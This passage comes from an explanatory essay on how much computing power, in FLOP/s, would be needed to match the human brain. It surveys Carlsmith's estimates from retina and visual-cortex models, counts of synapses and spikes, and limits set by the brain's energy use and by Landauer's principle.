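Carlsmith treats these figures as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than the 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s he gets from counting synapses and neurons. One reason is that the amount of computation depends on design choices nobody has shown to be necessary. In the primate network, the first layer accounts for about 90 per cent of the arithmetic, so doubling the width of the image patch would more than triple the total. Another reason is that nobody has run such a network on a whole retina, and it is unclear how much of the network neighbouring cells could share. The researchers also designed these networks to predict accurately rather than to minimise computation, and bigger networks generally predict better.

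Carlsmith compares the salamander network with image classifiers. Some classifiers take in about 150,000 numbers per image, against the network's 2,500, and can process ten images a second on about 10^10 FLOP/s, half of what the network uses. They detect edges on the way to recognising objects, so they presumably do some of the retina's work and a lot more. The comparison slightly favours the classifiers, because the salamander network has to follow changes much faster than ten times a second, but it suggests that the network uses more computing than the retina's job requires.

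The primate network uses about 100,000 times as much computing per ganglion cell as Moravec estimated, and speed also explains part of this gap. Running 1,200 steps a second instead of ten accounts for a factor of about 120, and doing more arithmetic at each step accounts for about a thousand. Some extra speed is probably necessary. Certain ganglion cells fire sooner after the light dims than after it brightens, so the timing of the first spike can indicate which of the two happened. A program that updated ten times a second would blur that difference. It is much less clear whether timing differences as small as 0.83 milliseconds, the length of one step in the network, matter to the brain.

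A network can also predict a response well without working the way the retina does. Virgili and Marre describe a deep network that correctly predicted how ganglion cells respond to a missing flash. Its builders examined its parts and suggested that the response comes from several types of bipolar cell, with different timing, feeding one ganglion cell. Later work found that the key component is an amacrine cell whose inhibitory synapses weaken with use. The network produced the same output by a different mechanism, and there is no reason to think that this mechanism takes the same amount of computation as the retina's.

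However, Carlsmith notes that these networks leave out colour, adaptation to light and the correlations between neighbouring cells, and that the researchers trained them on a narrow range of images. More recent models fill some of the gaps. The one in *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* captures correlations across a population of ganglion cells, while *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* describes a search through coloured, moving stimuli for the ones that most excite each mouse ganglion cell. A model that covered all of this might need more computing power than Carlsmith's two examples, even if its builders tried to make it efficient.

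### How far simple models go

Meister suggested in an interview with Carlsmith that less computing power would be needed. *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (Open Philanthropy, 2019) records his opinion that predicting the retina's output doesn't require detailed simulations of each neuron's branches. Point-neuron models, which treat a neuron as a single unit with one level of activity, work well when connected by simple synapses. He said that current models explained about 80 per cent of the variance in responses to natural scenes. A model of the whole retina would need at most one point neuron per cell, and probably fewer, because the retina repeats the same circuits. He expected adaptation to light to add little computation, since a model with three variables gets it about 80 per cent right.

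Meister did not turn this into a figure, but a calculation by Sarpeshkar, which Carlsmith cites, gives some idea of what it might be. Sarpeshkar allowed at least one multiplication per synapse, 12 times a second. With about a billion synapses, that comes to at least 10^10 FLOP/s for the retina, ten times Moravec's figure and a thousandth of the lower of the two network estimates. Carlsmith found little justification for the assumptions, so the calculation only illustrates how low an estimate based on simple neurons and synapses could be.

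The 80 per cent figure looks optimistic for the average cell. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) tested a retina model on 36 ganglion cells, using natural scenes not included in its training. The median correlation between prediction and response was 0.42, or 0.60 after correction for noise in the recordings. The best cell reached 0.85, or 0.89 after correction. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of variance explained, so after correction the model explains about 79 per cent of the variance for its best cell and 36 per cent for the median one. A different model or set of recordings might do better, but on this evidence models reach 80 per cent only for cells that are easy to predict.

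Bigger models don't necessarily close the gap. Sridhar and colleagues built a very small one for their marmoset cells. It calculates the average brightness in a cell's receptive field and the contrast there, meaning how much the brightness varies from point to point, and then predicts

firing rate = f(brightness + w × contrast).

Once the experimenters have measured the cell's receptive field and its response over time, the model's only free parameters are the weight w and the three numbers that set the shape of f. Compared with a model that used brightness alone, its correlation with real responses to natural films was 5 or 6 per cent higher for parasol cells and 32 per cent higher for a group of large cells. Midget cells showed no improvement.

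Sridhar and colleagues also compared their model with a more complex one that divides each receptive field into several smaller filters, somewhat like Meister's bipolar cells. On flickering checkerboards, the small model did better for most cells. The complex model has far more parameters to fit and might well catch up with longer recordings. It came closer for parasol cells that had produced more spikes. Because a larger model can do worse when data are limited, it is hard to infer how much computing a cell needs from the size of a fitted model, and the result doesn't prove that four parameters are enough for a ganglion cell.

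### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

The same approach can start from the visual cortex, with an image classifier in place of the edge detector. The comparison has some basis, since neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to edges at particular angles, as do units in the early layers of most classifiers. Carlsmith cites a 2019 study by Cadena and colleagues, who showed natural images to monkeys and recorded from V1. A model based on a classifier's internal features explained 51.6 per cent of the explainable variance. A network trained directly on the recordings did no better, at 49.8 per cent.

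Carlsmith used EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier designed to use little computation. It sorts images into 1,000 categories, and the correct one is among its top five predictions about 95 per cent of the time, roughly what a human achieved on the same test. Each image takes about 10^9 FLOP. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s.

To get from the classifier to an estimate for the brain, Carlsmith guessed what share of the visual cortex works on this kind of task and how much more computing the classifier would need to be as good as a person. He also used a rough figure of one to ten billion neurons in the visual cortex, or 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's total.

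| Estimate | Share of visual cortex doing the task | Share of whole brain | Extra computing for human level | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1 only | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

In the middle case, for example, human-level classification takes 100 × 10^10 = 10^12 FLOP/s. If between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain does this work, matching the whole brain takes between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s.

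The lower multipliers have at least a loose basis. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, several times the number of inputs to the classifier, and Carlsmith rounds this ratio to a factor of ten. A larger classifier that handles everyday photographs better takes about 100 times as much computing. The factor of 1,000 allows for further improvement, and he says he pulled it more or less "out of thin air". People also recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of thing, down to a particular mug or chair.

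The share of the cortex's computing that a classifier could replace is even harder to estimate. Cadena and colleagues found that the image accounted for more than 15 per cent of the variation in firing in only about half of the V1 neurons they recorded. In those neurons, it accounted for 28 per cent on average. If classifiers can predict half of that variation, they predict 14 per cent in half of the neurons, or about 7 per cent of the activity in V1. This falls within the range of Carlsmith's guesses, but a classifier that predicts 7 per cent of the activity could not necessarily replace 7 per cent of the computing.

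Carlsmith doubts that the question has a good answer, and compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It isn't obvious that "at least a millionth" would be a safe reply. The estimate also depends on the choice of task. A program that finds and locates several objects in an image, instead of labelling the whole image, takes about 300 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2. Starting from that program would raise the estimate by a few orders of magnitude unless the assumed share of the cortex also rose.

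To get an estimate much above 10^17 FLOP/s, he would have to assume that 1 per cent of V1 does the work of more than a thousand such classifiers. He finds that hard to believe, which he takes as weak evidence that the range he got by counting synapses is not far too low.

Estimates based on other skills are lower. Carlsmith quotes two by the engineer Eric Drexler, who scaled up from speech recognition to get 10^12 FLOP/s for the brain and from translation to get 10^13. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached 10^14 calculations a second from a program that locates sounds. Carlsmith did not check these estimates. Each relies on a guess that the skill occupies 0.1 or 1 per cent of the brain, so their rough agreement with the low end of the table means little.

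### Whether the retina is typical

The visual cortex has the advantage of being more like the rest of the brain than the retina is, but its function is much less clear. Meister pointed out in the Open Philanthropy interview that the retina's function is fairly unambiguous, because it is the source of all visual input to the brain. Deeper in the brain, a researcher who records spikes can't tell which features matter and which are accidents of how the tissue works. Even in V1, the neurons that respond to what a mouse sees are also affected by its movements, and they respond differently to identical landmarks depending on where the mouse thinks it is in a maze.

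Learning is another difference. Meister said that people had looked in the retina for something more sophisticated than adaptation, such as image storage, but had not found it.

The retina is still complex. Some of its neurons, for example, carry different signals in different branches. Yet point neurons account for most of what it does, and Meister sees this as a lesson for the rest of the brain. Neurons may be capable of elaborate computation that they don't always perform. He said in the interview that one point is not enough for the large pyramidal cells of the cortex, but thought that two would capture them fairly well, which would only double the computation. Carlsmith notes that scientists may have succeeded with simple models in the retina because such models happen to work there, which would weaken the argument. They may equally have succeeded because the retina's inputs and outputs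 are so easy to reach, in which case the same models could work elsewhere.

Meister was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to set an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating the brain. He expected human-level AI to need less, because the brain uses huge numbers of noisy neurons to represent the same variable and a computer doesn't have to. The retina has little of this redundancy. It has roughly one ganglion cell of each type for each point in the image, so a million fibres carry close to a million different signals. If groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain mostly duplicate one another's signals, an estimate that assigns each neuron as much computing as a retinal neuron will be too high.

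But in a more recent article, Meister questions how common that redundancy is. Many neuroscientists believe that a few underlying variables explain the activity of large populations of neurons in the cortex. He thinks it implausible that the prefrontal cortex would use a billion neurons to keep track of three variables. Experiments that involve only a handful of variables can't reveal any others, so the apparent redundancy may come from the experiments. If so, a computer can leave out less, and the retina is a less reliable guide to the upper limit.

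## Counting neurons, synapses and spikes

A counting estimate starts from the neurons or synapses of the whole brain, so it doesn't depend on the retina being typical of the brain. The researcher multiplies their number by how often each one is active and by the computing needed to represent each event. The difficulty is deciding which events matter and how much arithmetic to count for each.

### Early counts

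The 1976 essay in which Moravec estimated the computing power of the visual system also contains a count for the whole brain. He treated a neuron as a switch that is either firing or not firing and can change about once a millisecond. He assumed that a human nervous system has 40 billion neurons, that it uses them efficiently, and that processing happens in the neurons and their connections rather than in chemical codes inside the cells. Forty billion switches can produce up to 40 billion bits of information each time they change, so the brain's rate is

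40 × 10^9 bits ÷ 0.001 seconds = 4 × 10^13 bits per second.

Moravec rated his PDP-10 in the same way. In a microsecond, the machine could execute one of 32 instructions, using one of 16 registers and one of 262,144 memory locations. That makes 2^27 possibilities, or 27 bits per microsecond, which is 27 million bits a second. By this measure, the brain is about 1.5 million times as powerful. He also calculated a lower rating of 8.5 million bits a second, because many sequences of instructions give the same result in any order. The lower rating would raise the ratio to nearly five million, but he settled for "about a million".

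This measure counts unpredictability rather than useful work, so a machine whose next state is certain scores zero however much it computes. The brain reaches 4 × 10^13 only if every neuron is as likely to be firing as not in any millisecond, which means about 500 spikes a second. At one spike a second, Moravec's formula gives about 11 bits a second for each neuron instead of 1,000, and the brain's total falls to about 5 × 10^11.

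Later authors mostly counted synapses. Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by about 10 impulses a second to get 10^16 synapse operations a second, at least a hundred times his estimate from scaling up the retina. He found the gap unsurprising because a synapse operation is more elementary than the additions he had counted in the retina. He concluded that the brain's raw computing power lies between 10^13 and 10^16 operations a second.

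Carlsmith's survey of the literature includes a higher count from 1998 by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second at every synapse, and 5 bits in each signal. These multiply to 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations a second. In 1999 Kurzweil assumed 10^14 connections, each making 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16. In 2005 he kept the same number of connections and assumed that each resets in five milliseconds, which gives about 10^16 events a second. He then assumed 1,000 calculations per event to cover interactions between signals inside dendrites, and reached an upper limit of 10^19 calculations a second for simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce a personality.

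The last column of the table shows what each count would give if the average synapse received one signal a second.

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Computing per signal | Published total | Total at one signal a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 operation | 10^16 | 10^15 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits | 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 |
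| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^14 | 200 | 1,000 calculations | 10^19 | 10^17 |

Merkle's total and Kurzweil's first one are within a factor of two of each other, but this is partly luck, because Kurzweil assumed a tenth as many synapses and twenty times the activity. The estimates also all treat a signal at a synapse as the basic unit of the brain's computing, so if that assumption is wrong, they are all wrong.

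### How often neurons fire

A counting estimate based on spikes is proportional to the firing rate, and early writers mostly guessed too high. Neurons can reach rates of 100 or 200 spikes a second in a burst, but in the recordings Carlsmith reviewed, neurons in living brains usually fired between 0.01 and 10 times a second. Even those figures may be too high on average, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. One estimate is that more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

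The brain's energy supply also limits how often neurons can fire. Lennie (2003) estimated the energy each spike uses and concluded that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes a second. Even when he chose every assumption to minimize the energy per spike, he got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Unless these calculations are badly wrong, Bostrom's and Kurzweil's rates are impossible as averages, and Merkle's 10 a second is probably too high.

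Carlsmith gave most weight to the energy evidence and used 0.1 to 1 spike a second. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives a higher range, 0.5 to 4, for typical recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus, and says that some cortical neurons may average 10 to 20 or more during tasks. Many of these recordings come from clinical patients, and they could share the bias towards active cells.

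The number of synapses is less uncertain, at least in the neocortex, the large folded outer part of the brain. The same report estimates that the neocortex has 164 trillion synapses, give or take 17 per cent, which is far more precise than the tenfold range for the whole brain. If each synapse receives between 0.16 and 4 spikes a second, together they receive between 2.6 × 10^13 and 6.6 × 10^14 a second. This is a 25-fold range, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the firing rate.

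### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith starts from the idea that processes inside a cell can affect a person's behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduced the signalling could therefore ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. He divides the computation into passing spikes across synapses, deciding when a neuron fires, learning, and other kinds of signalling.

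The count for synapses is

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving per second

and then

10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The low figure of 1 FLOP covers adding the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage. This addition doesn't need high precision, since most estimates put the precision of the brain's synaptic weights at a few bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough.

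In a real synapse, the channels that a spike opens in the receiving cell take time to close, so the spike's effect has a pattern over time as well as a size. Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike for this. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 covers it and leaves some room for other complications, such as randomness in whether a spike releases any chemical. He thinks imitating this randomness would take little computation, though the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him that the brain may manipulate it in complicated ways.

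Deciding when neurons fire may take more computing than their number suggests. The brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, but the estimate for synapses counts computing only when a spike arrives, while a program may have to check every neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second to see whether it should fire. Carlsmith compares several neuron models, from the simple units in artificial neural networks to the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic description of how a neuron's channels open and close as its voltage changes.

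| Model of the neuron | Arithmetic per step | Length of step | 10^11 neurons, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit | 1 FLOP | 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 FLOP | 1 millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 FLOP | 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 |

The totals match the range for synapses. They could be lower, because a program might collect a neuron's inputs over a period and then compute all its spikes for that period at once, as Christiano suggested.

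Carlsmith thinks that the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more than enough, and his main evidence is that simpler models predict spikes fairly well. One of them reproduced 96 per cent of the spikes of a more detailed model to within two milliseconds. Real cells are harder to predict. Another simple model predicted about 82 per cent of the spikes of one kind of neuron in a dish and 60 per cent of those of a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory neuron of the cortex. The researchers in that experiment injected current directly into the cell, which bypassed any processing of incoming signals by the dendrites.

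Success with single cells also hasn't led to a working model of a whole nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one in a wide range of situations. This failure shows how little anyone knows about which details a model has to include. It isn't evidence for a much higher estimate, because Carlsmith doesn't think a shortage of computing power is the main obstacle.

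Learning is among the largest uncertainties in the calculation. Some of the processes involved are slow, which suggests they need little computation. In adult mice, for example, only 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. For faster changes, Carlsmith looked at how much computation known learning rules need. A Hebbian rule, which adjusts a synapse according to the activity of the cells on both sides, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method behind most current AI, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. A more elaborate model gives each synapse several interacting variables, which helps keep new memories from overwriting old ones, and may multiply the computation by 2 to 30.

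All of these rules fit within 100 FLOP for each arriving spike, but nobody knows which of them, if any, the brain uses. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also adjust its ion channels as it learns. The brain has far more ion channels than synapses, so a model that tracked them could need much more computation.

Carlsmith expects the remaining kinds of signal to add little, because most are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. Neuropeptides are large signalling molecules that spread to groups of cells. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of them. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, so even if each needed as much computing as a neuron, they would only double the total. One estimate is that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron.

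Carlsmith's case is weaker for electrical synapses, which let current flow directly from one cell to another. A program might have to update them at every step rather than only when a spike arrives. At a thousand steps a second, one would then take as much computing as a thousand ordinary synapses that each receive one spike a second. Carlsmith has to assume they are rare or easy to simplify, and he relies mainly on his impression that neuroscientists regard them as minor.

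Adding up synapses, firing decisions and learning would give about 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith leaves the range at 10^13 to 10^17 because the inputs are too rough to justify the correction. He also says he did not estimate the three parts independently, so their similar ranges don't confirm one another. He began with 1 FLOP per arriving spike, allowed a margin of 10 to 100 times, and noted that this would also cover many models of firing and learning.

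After consulting more than thirty experts and comparing this calculation with other methods, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. These are his subjective estimates, and he warns that the experts were not a representative sample. Those who agreed to talk to him, or were recommended by others, may have leaned towards low figures. Several also said that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling or the tradition a researcher trained in.

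### Why the brain might need more

Much of the range depends on counting operations per spike rather than per time step. A simulation that updates every synapse once a millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, performs 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, not counting any more complex operations. Some parts of the brain are more precise than a millisecond, such as the neurons in an owl's hearing system that respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, but these cases may be too rare to affect the total much.

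Dendrites could raise the figure too. In a simple model, a neuron adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A real dendrite can combine the signals on one branch in a more complicated way before passing the result on. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the branching shape limits the extra computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and each threshold step takes 10. Treating the neuron as a single point takes 1,010 FLOP, while dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own threshold step, takes 1,120. Even if every input had its own branch, the total would rise only about elevenfold.

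This works if the program processes every input at every step. If it processes only the spikes that arrive, as in Carlsmith's count for synapses, the baseline is much smaller, and updating a hundred branches every millisecond could multiply the computation needed by a hundred or more.

Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) found that much more computation was needed. They gave random inputs to a detailed biophysical model of one pyramidal cell from the cortex and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. Accurate predictions required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The difficulty therefore seems to come from how those receptors behave rather than from the model's general level of detail.

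Carlsmith estimated that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every millisecond of the cell's activity, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Giving each of 10^11 neurons such a network would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times his best guess for the brain.

Multiplying by every neuron in the brain overstates the total, because most of them are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum, which are very different from the large pyramidal cell in the study. Counting only the 16 billion neurons of the neocortex lowers the total to about 3 × 10^20, and many of those neurons are also smaller than the modelled cell. Beniaguev and colleagues also expected that a smaller network might do the same job, so their result is an upper limit on the computation needed to imitate the cell.

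Imitating a system can also take far more computing than the system itself performs. Carlsmith points out that a supercomputer's ability to predict a hurricane doesn't mean the hurricane can do everything the supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing whether a neuron really has the abilities of a deep network by teaching a single neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could learn this. If one did, it would be strong evidence against simple models of neurons.

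In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing a brain emulation would need at different levels of detail. Their figures are 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons, 10^18 for a network of individual spiking neurons, 10^25 for a simulation that includes the brain's metabolism, 10^27 for the states of its protein complexes, and 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith points out that the figure for the spiking network doesn't quite fit the method used elsewhere in their table, which would multiply 10^15 elements by 10 FLOP and 1,000 steps a second to give 10^19.

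In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants thought the right level of detail lay between the spiking network and the metabolism. That is higher than Carlsmith's range, but emulating a particular person may require details that a machine doing the same work doesn't need. The participants were also unlikely to be typical of neuroscientists.

### Why less might be enough

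If the brain uses many noisy neurons to represent the same variable, as Meister suggested, a computer could do the same job with much less computation. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) describe evidence that about ten variables capture most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons. Meister's later objection, that simple experiments can't reveal more than a few variables, applies to this evidence too. Carlsmith did not estimate how much computing such redundancy might save, but says with more time he would have looked into it first.

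He also tried the counting method on a computer chip. The V100, a graphics processor, has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion clock ticks a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow 1 FLOP for each transistor at each tick, which comes to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high. If neurons are more like transistors than arithmetic units, counting them could produce a similar overestimate for the brain.

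The comparison is a stronger argument against estimates that assume every part of the brain is updated at every step than against Carlsmith's count for synapses, which includes computation only for spikes that arrive. A count at the wrong level can be too low as well as too high. If simple models of neurons leave out something essential, no number of them will match the brain.

Carlsmith (2020) notes in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* that the brain evolved under limits that engineers don't face. It has to fit inside a skull, run on little energy, grow from a limited set of genes and use slow, unreliable parts. Evolution also can't discard an old design and start again. An engineer might therefore find a way to do the same job with less computation.

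De Schutter says that evolution works by adding complexity rather than simplifying, and that there are good reasons for the complexity it has added. If he is right, a program that leaves out most of that complexity could fail. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower estimate more convincing overall.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) derives its figures from its own model of the brain. The model uses 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per neuron at each step and runs 1,000 to 2,000 steps a second, the fastest a neuron could fire given the brief pause it needs after each spike. With 86 billion neurons, the total is between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A second calculation, based on the model's estimate of how much information a brain can store, gives 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

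Most of the difference from Carlsmith's best guess comes from the number of steps. If each neuron needed computing only when it fired, and fired once a second, the first calculation would give 8.6 × 10^13 to 8.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, just below 10^15. The second calculation depends on a storage figure of 7.5 × 10^18 bytes, 75,000 times Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's earlier figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per mind to calculate how many digital minds the world's computers could run. It describes this figure as the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities in a brain-like way. The figure is close to Carlsmith's median for one particular type of brain model, but he did not present it as the minimum computing power that a human-level mind could use.

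Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, takes 10^16 FLOP/s as the equivalent of one human brain and uses it to convert the computing that a civilisation's energy could support into a number of brains. The figure comes from earlier work by Levy and Calvert and by Sandberg and Bostrom. Sharma gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17, which leaves out the lower part of Carlsmith's range and most of Sandberg and Bostrom's table. Sharma calculates that if all the energy people use today went into computing, it would support about 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, or two billion brains. Using Carlsmith's 10^15 instead would raise that number to twenty billion.

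## Limits from the brain's energy use and internal communication

Every spike uses energy, and the brain's supply is limited. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). Most estimates put its power use at about 20 watts. If the minimum energy per operation is known, dividing the brain's power by it gives the maximum number of operations per second. However, it is hard to decide what counts as an operation and how much energy it must use.

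### Merkle's millimetre steps

Merkle treated moving a spike one millimetre along an axon as the basic operation. Many axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulator, with gaps about a millimetre apart. The spike jumps from gap to gap, and each jump discharges a stretch of membrane that the cell must then recharge.

The energy this takes depends on the membrane's capacitance, which is the charge it stores per volt. Merkle assumed a small gap with a capacitance of 3 × 10^-13 farads. The insulated stretch between gaps is 500 times as long but stores 250 times less charge for its area, so it adds another 6 × 10^-13. The voltage driving the charge is about 0.11 volts, so

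energy per jump = ½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules.

Merkle estimated the brain's total power use at 25 watts and reduced the figure to 10 to allow for energy that does no useful computing. Ten watts can power at most 2 × 10^15 jumps a second.

To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses. He used his limit of 100 synapses in a row for recognising an image, and estimated that the signal travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so one jump corresponds to one synapse operation. The result is a fifth of the 10^16 he got by counting synapses.

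This conversion is the weak step. One hundred synapses is a maximum, and if the signal passed only 20, the same energy would support 4 × 10^14 synapse operations. But Merkle followed a single path, and a real axon branches and delivers each spike to thousands of synapses, which could raise the estimate.

Merkle's figure for the energy per jump is probably too low. He acknowledged that fibres without myelin use more, but thought his limit was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. By his formula, a bare fibre a third of a micrometre thick would use about 12 times as much energy per millimetre, and much of the local wiring in the cortex is bare. If each jump takes more energy, the brain can make fewer of them, so his limit would still hold as an upper bound but would be higher than it needs to be.

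A calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier does not address distance. In *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) reports Meier's figures as 10^11 spikes a second at 10^-10 joules each, which use 10 watts, and 10^15 signals arriving at synapses each second at 10^-14 joules each, which use another 10 watts. The brain's energy supply would therefore be enough for 10^15 signals a second, though Meier assumed the firing rate.

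Neither calculation limits how much computing a program needs for each signal. Merkle's maximum becomes 2 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s if each signal takes the 1 to 100 FLOP that Carlsmith allows.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

A more general limit applies to any machine that discards information. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least

E = k × T × ln 2

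joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it has a single known value, so the machine has fewer possible states. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the machine and its surroundings, taken together, to lose possible states, so the surroundings have to gain some. They do so by absorbing heat. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, explains that adding energy to almost any system gives it more states to be in, and that temperature is the exchange rate between the two.

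Moravec used a version of this limit in 1976 to compare the efficiency of brains and computers. He left out the factor of ln 2 and assumed a temperature of 300 kelvin. His figure of 4 × 10^13 bits a second for the brain would need at least 1.7 × 10^-7 watts. He believed the brain used 40 watts, so he put its efficiency at about 10^-8 of the physical maximum. His PDP-10 computer used 10 kilowatts and had an efficiency of only 10^-18.

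Single logic gates were much more efficient than the whole machine. A standard gate of the time reached 10^-10, and a newer type was about as efficient as neurons. Moravec blamed the difference on the way a general-purpose computer is organised, and concluded that known gates, wired in the right way, could match a human nervous system on no more power than a brain uses. Nobody knew how to design such a machine. By his formula, the brain would be about 80 times less efficient if neurons fired once a second instead of the 500 times he assumed.

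Carlsmith used Landauer's limit to look for a ceiling on the computing power needed to match the brain. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts allow at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Sandberg gives 1.6 × 10^22, but his energy per erasure matches the formula's result with a base-10 logarithm instead of the natural logarithm.

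If each FLOP erased just one bit, an ideal machine running on the brain's power could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Ordinary arithmetic erases more. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get an 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits, and the circuits that do it erase many more in intermediate steps.

| Type of operation | Bits erased per operation | Maximum per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised FLOP | 1 | 7 × 10^21 |
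| 8-bit FLOP, counting only the lost input | 8 | 9 × 10^20 |
| 8-bit multiplication in an efficient digital circuit | 512 | 10^19 |

### Why this is not a strict ceiling

These figures are upper limits on what a computer could do on 20 watts. They limit the computing needed to match a brain only if the brain works by similar operations. Carlsmith explains this by extending his bridge analogy. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds of it. If the old bridge is made of brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another. But if it is made of steel, it may contain hardly any mortar, and the town can't work out from the mortar how many bricks it needs.

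Computers can also, in principle, avoid erasing bits, an approach called reversible computing. Multiplication normally loses information because many pairs of numbers have the same product, but a machine that keeps one of the inputs along with the product can usually recover the other. Reversible computing needs fairly little extra memory and time, but it is hard to build hardware that wastes almost no energy.

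In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020), Christiano says that Landauer's principle alone gives no upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. If proteins could somehow multiply large matrices directly, the principle would only require that the multiplications be reversible, and reversible ones are just as useful for deep learning. Kaplan didn't think this was a helpful example of what the brain might be doing.

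Both nevertheless expect the ceiling to hold, because the brain's parts waste so much energy. A typical spike in the cortex releases more than 10^10 times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, mostly to pass on about one bit. Kaplan points out that a system cannot be close to reversible if it makes its signals large enough to stand out from noise, or if it relies on chemicals diffusing across a gap.

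Christiano would bet that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, which fuels cells, to do the equivalent of one FLOP. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses no more than about 10^20 of these molecules a second, which would lower the ceiling to about 10^19 FLOP/s. This kind of argument depends on how much useful work people think biology can get from a given amount of energy and, as Carlsmith acknowledges, hardly at all on Landauer's principle.

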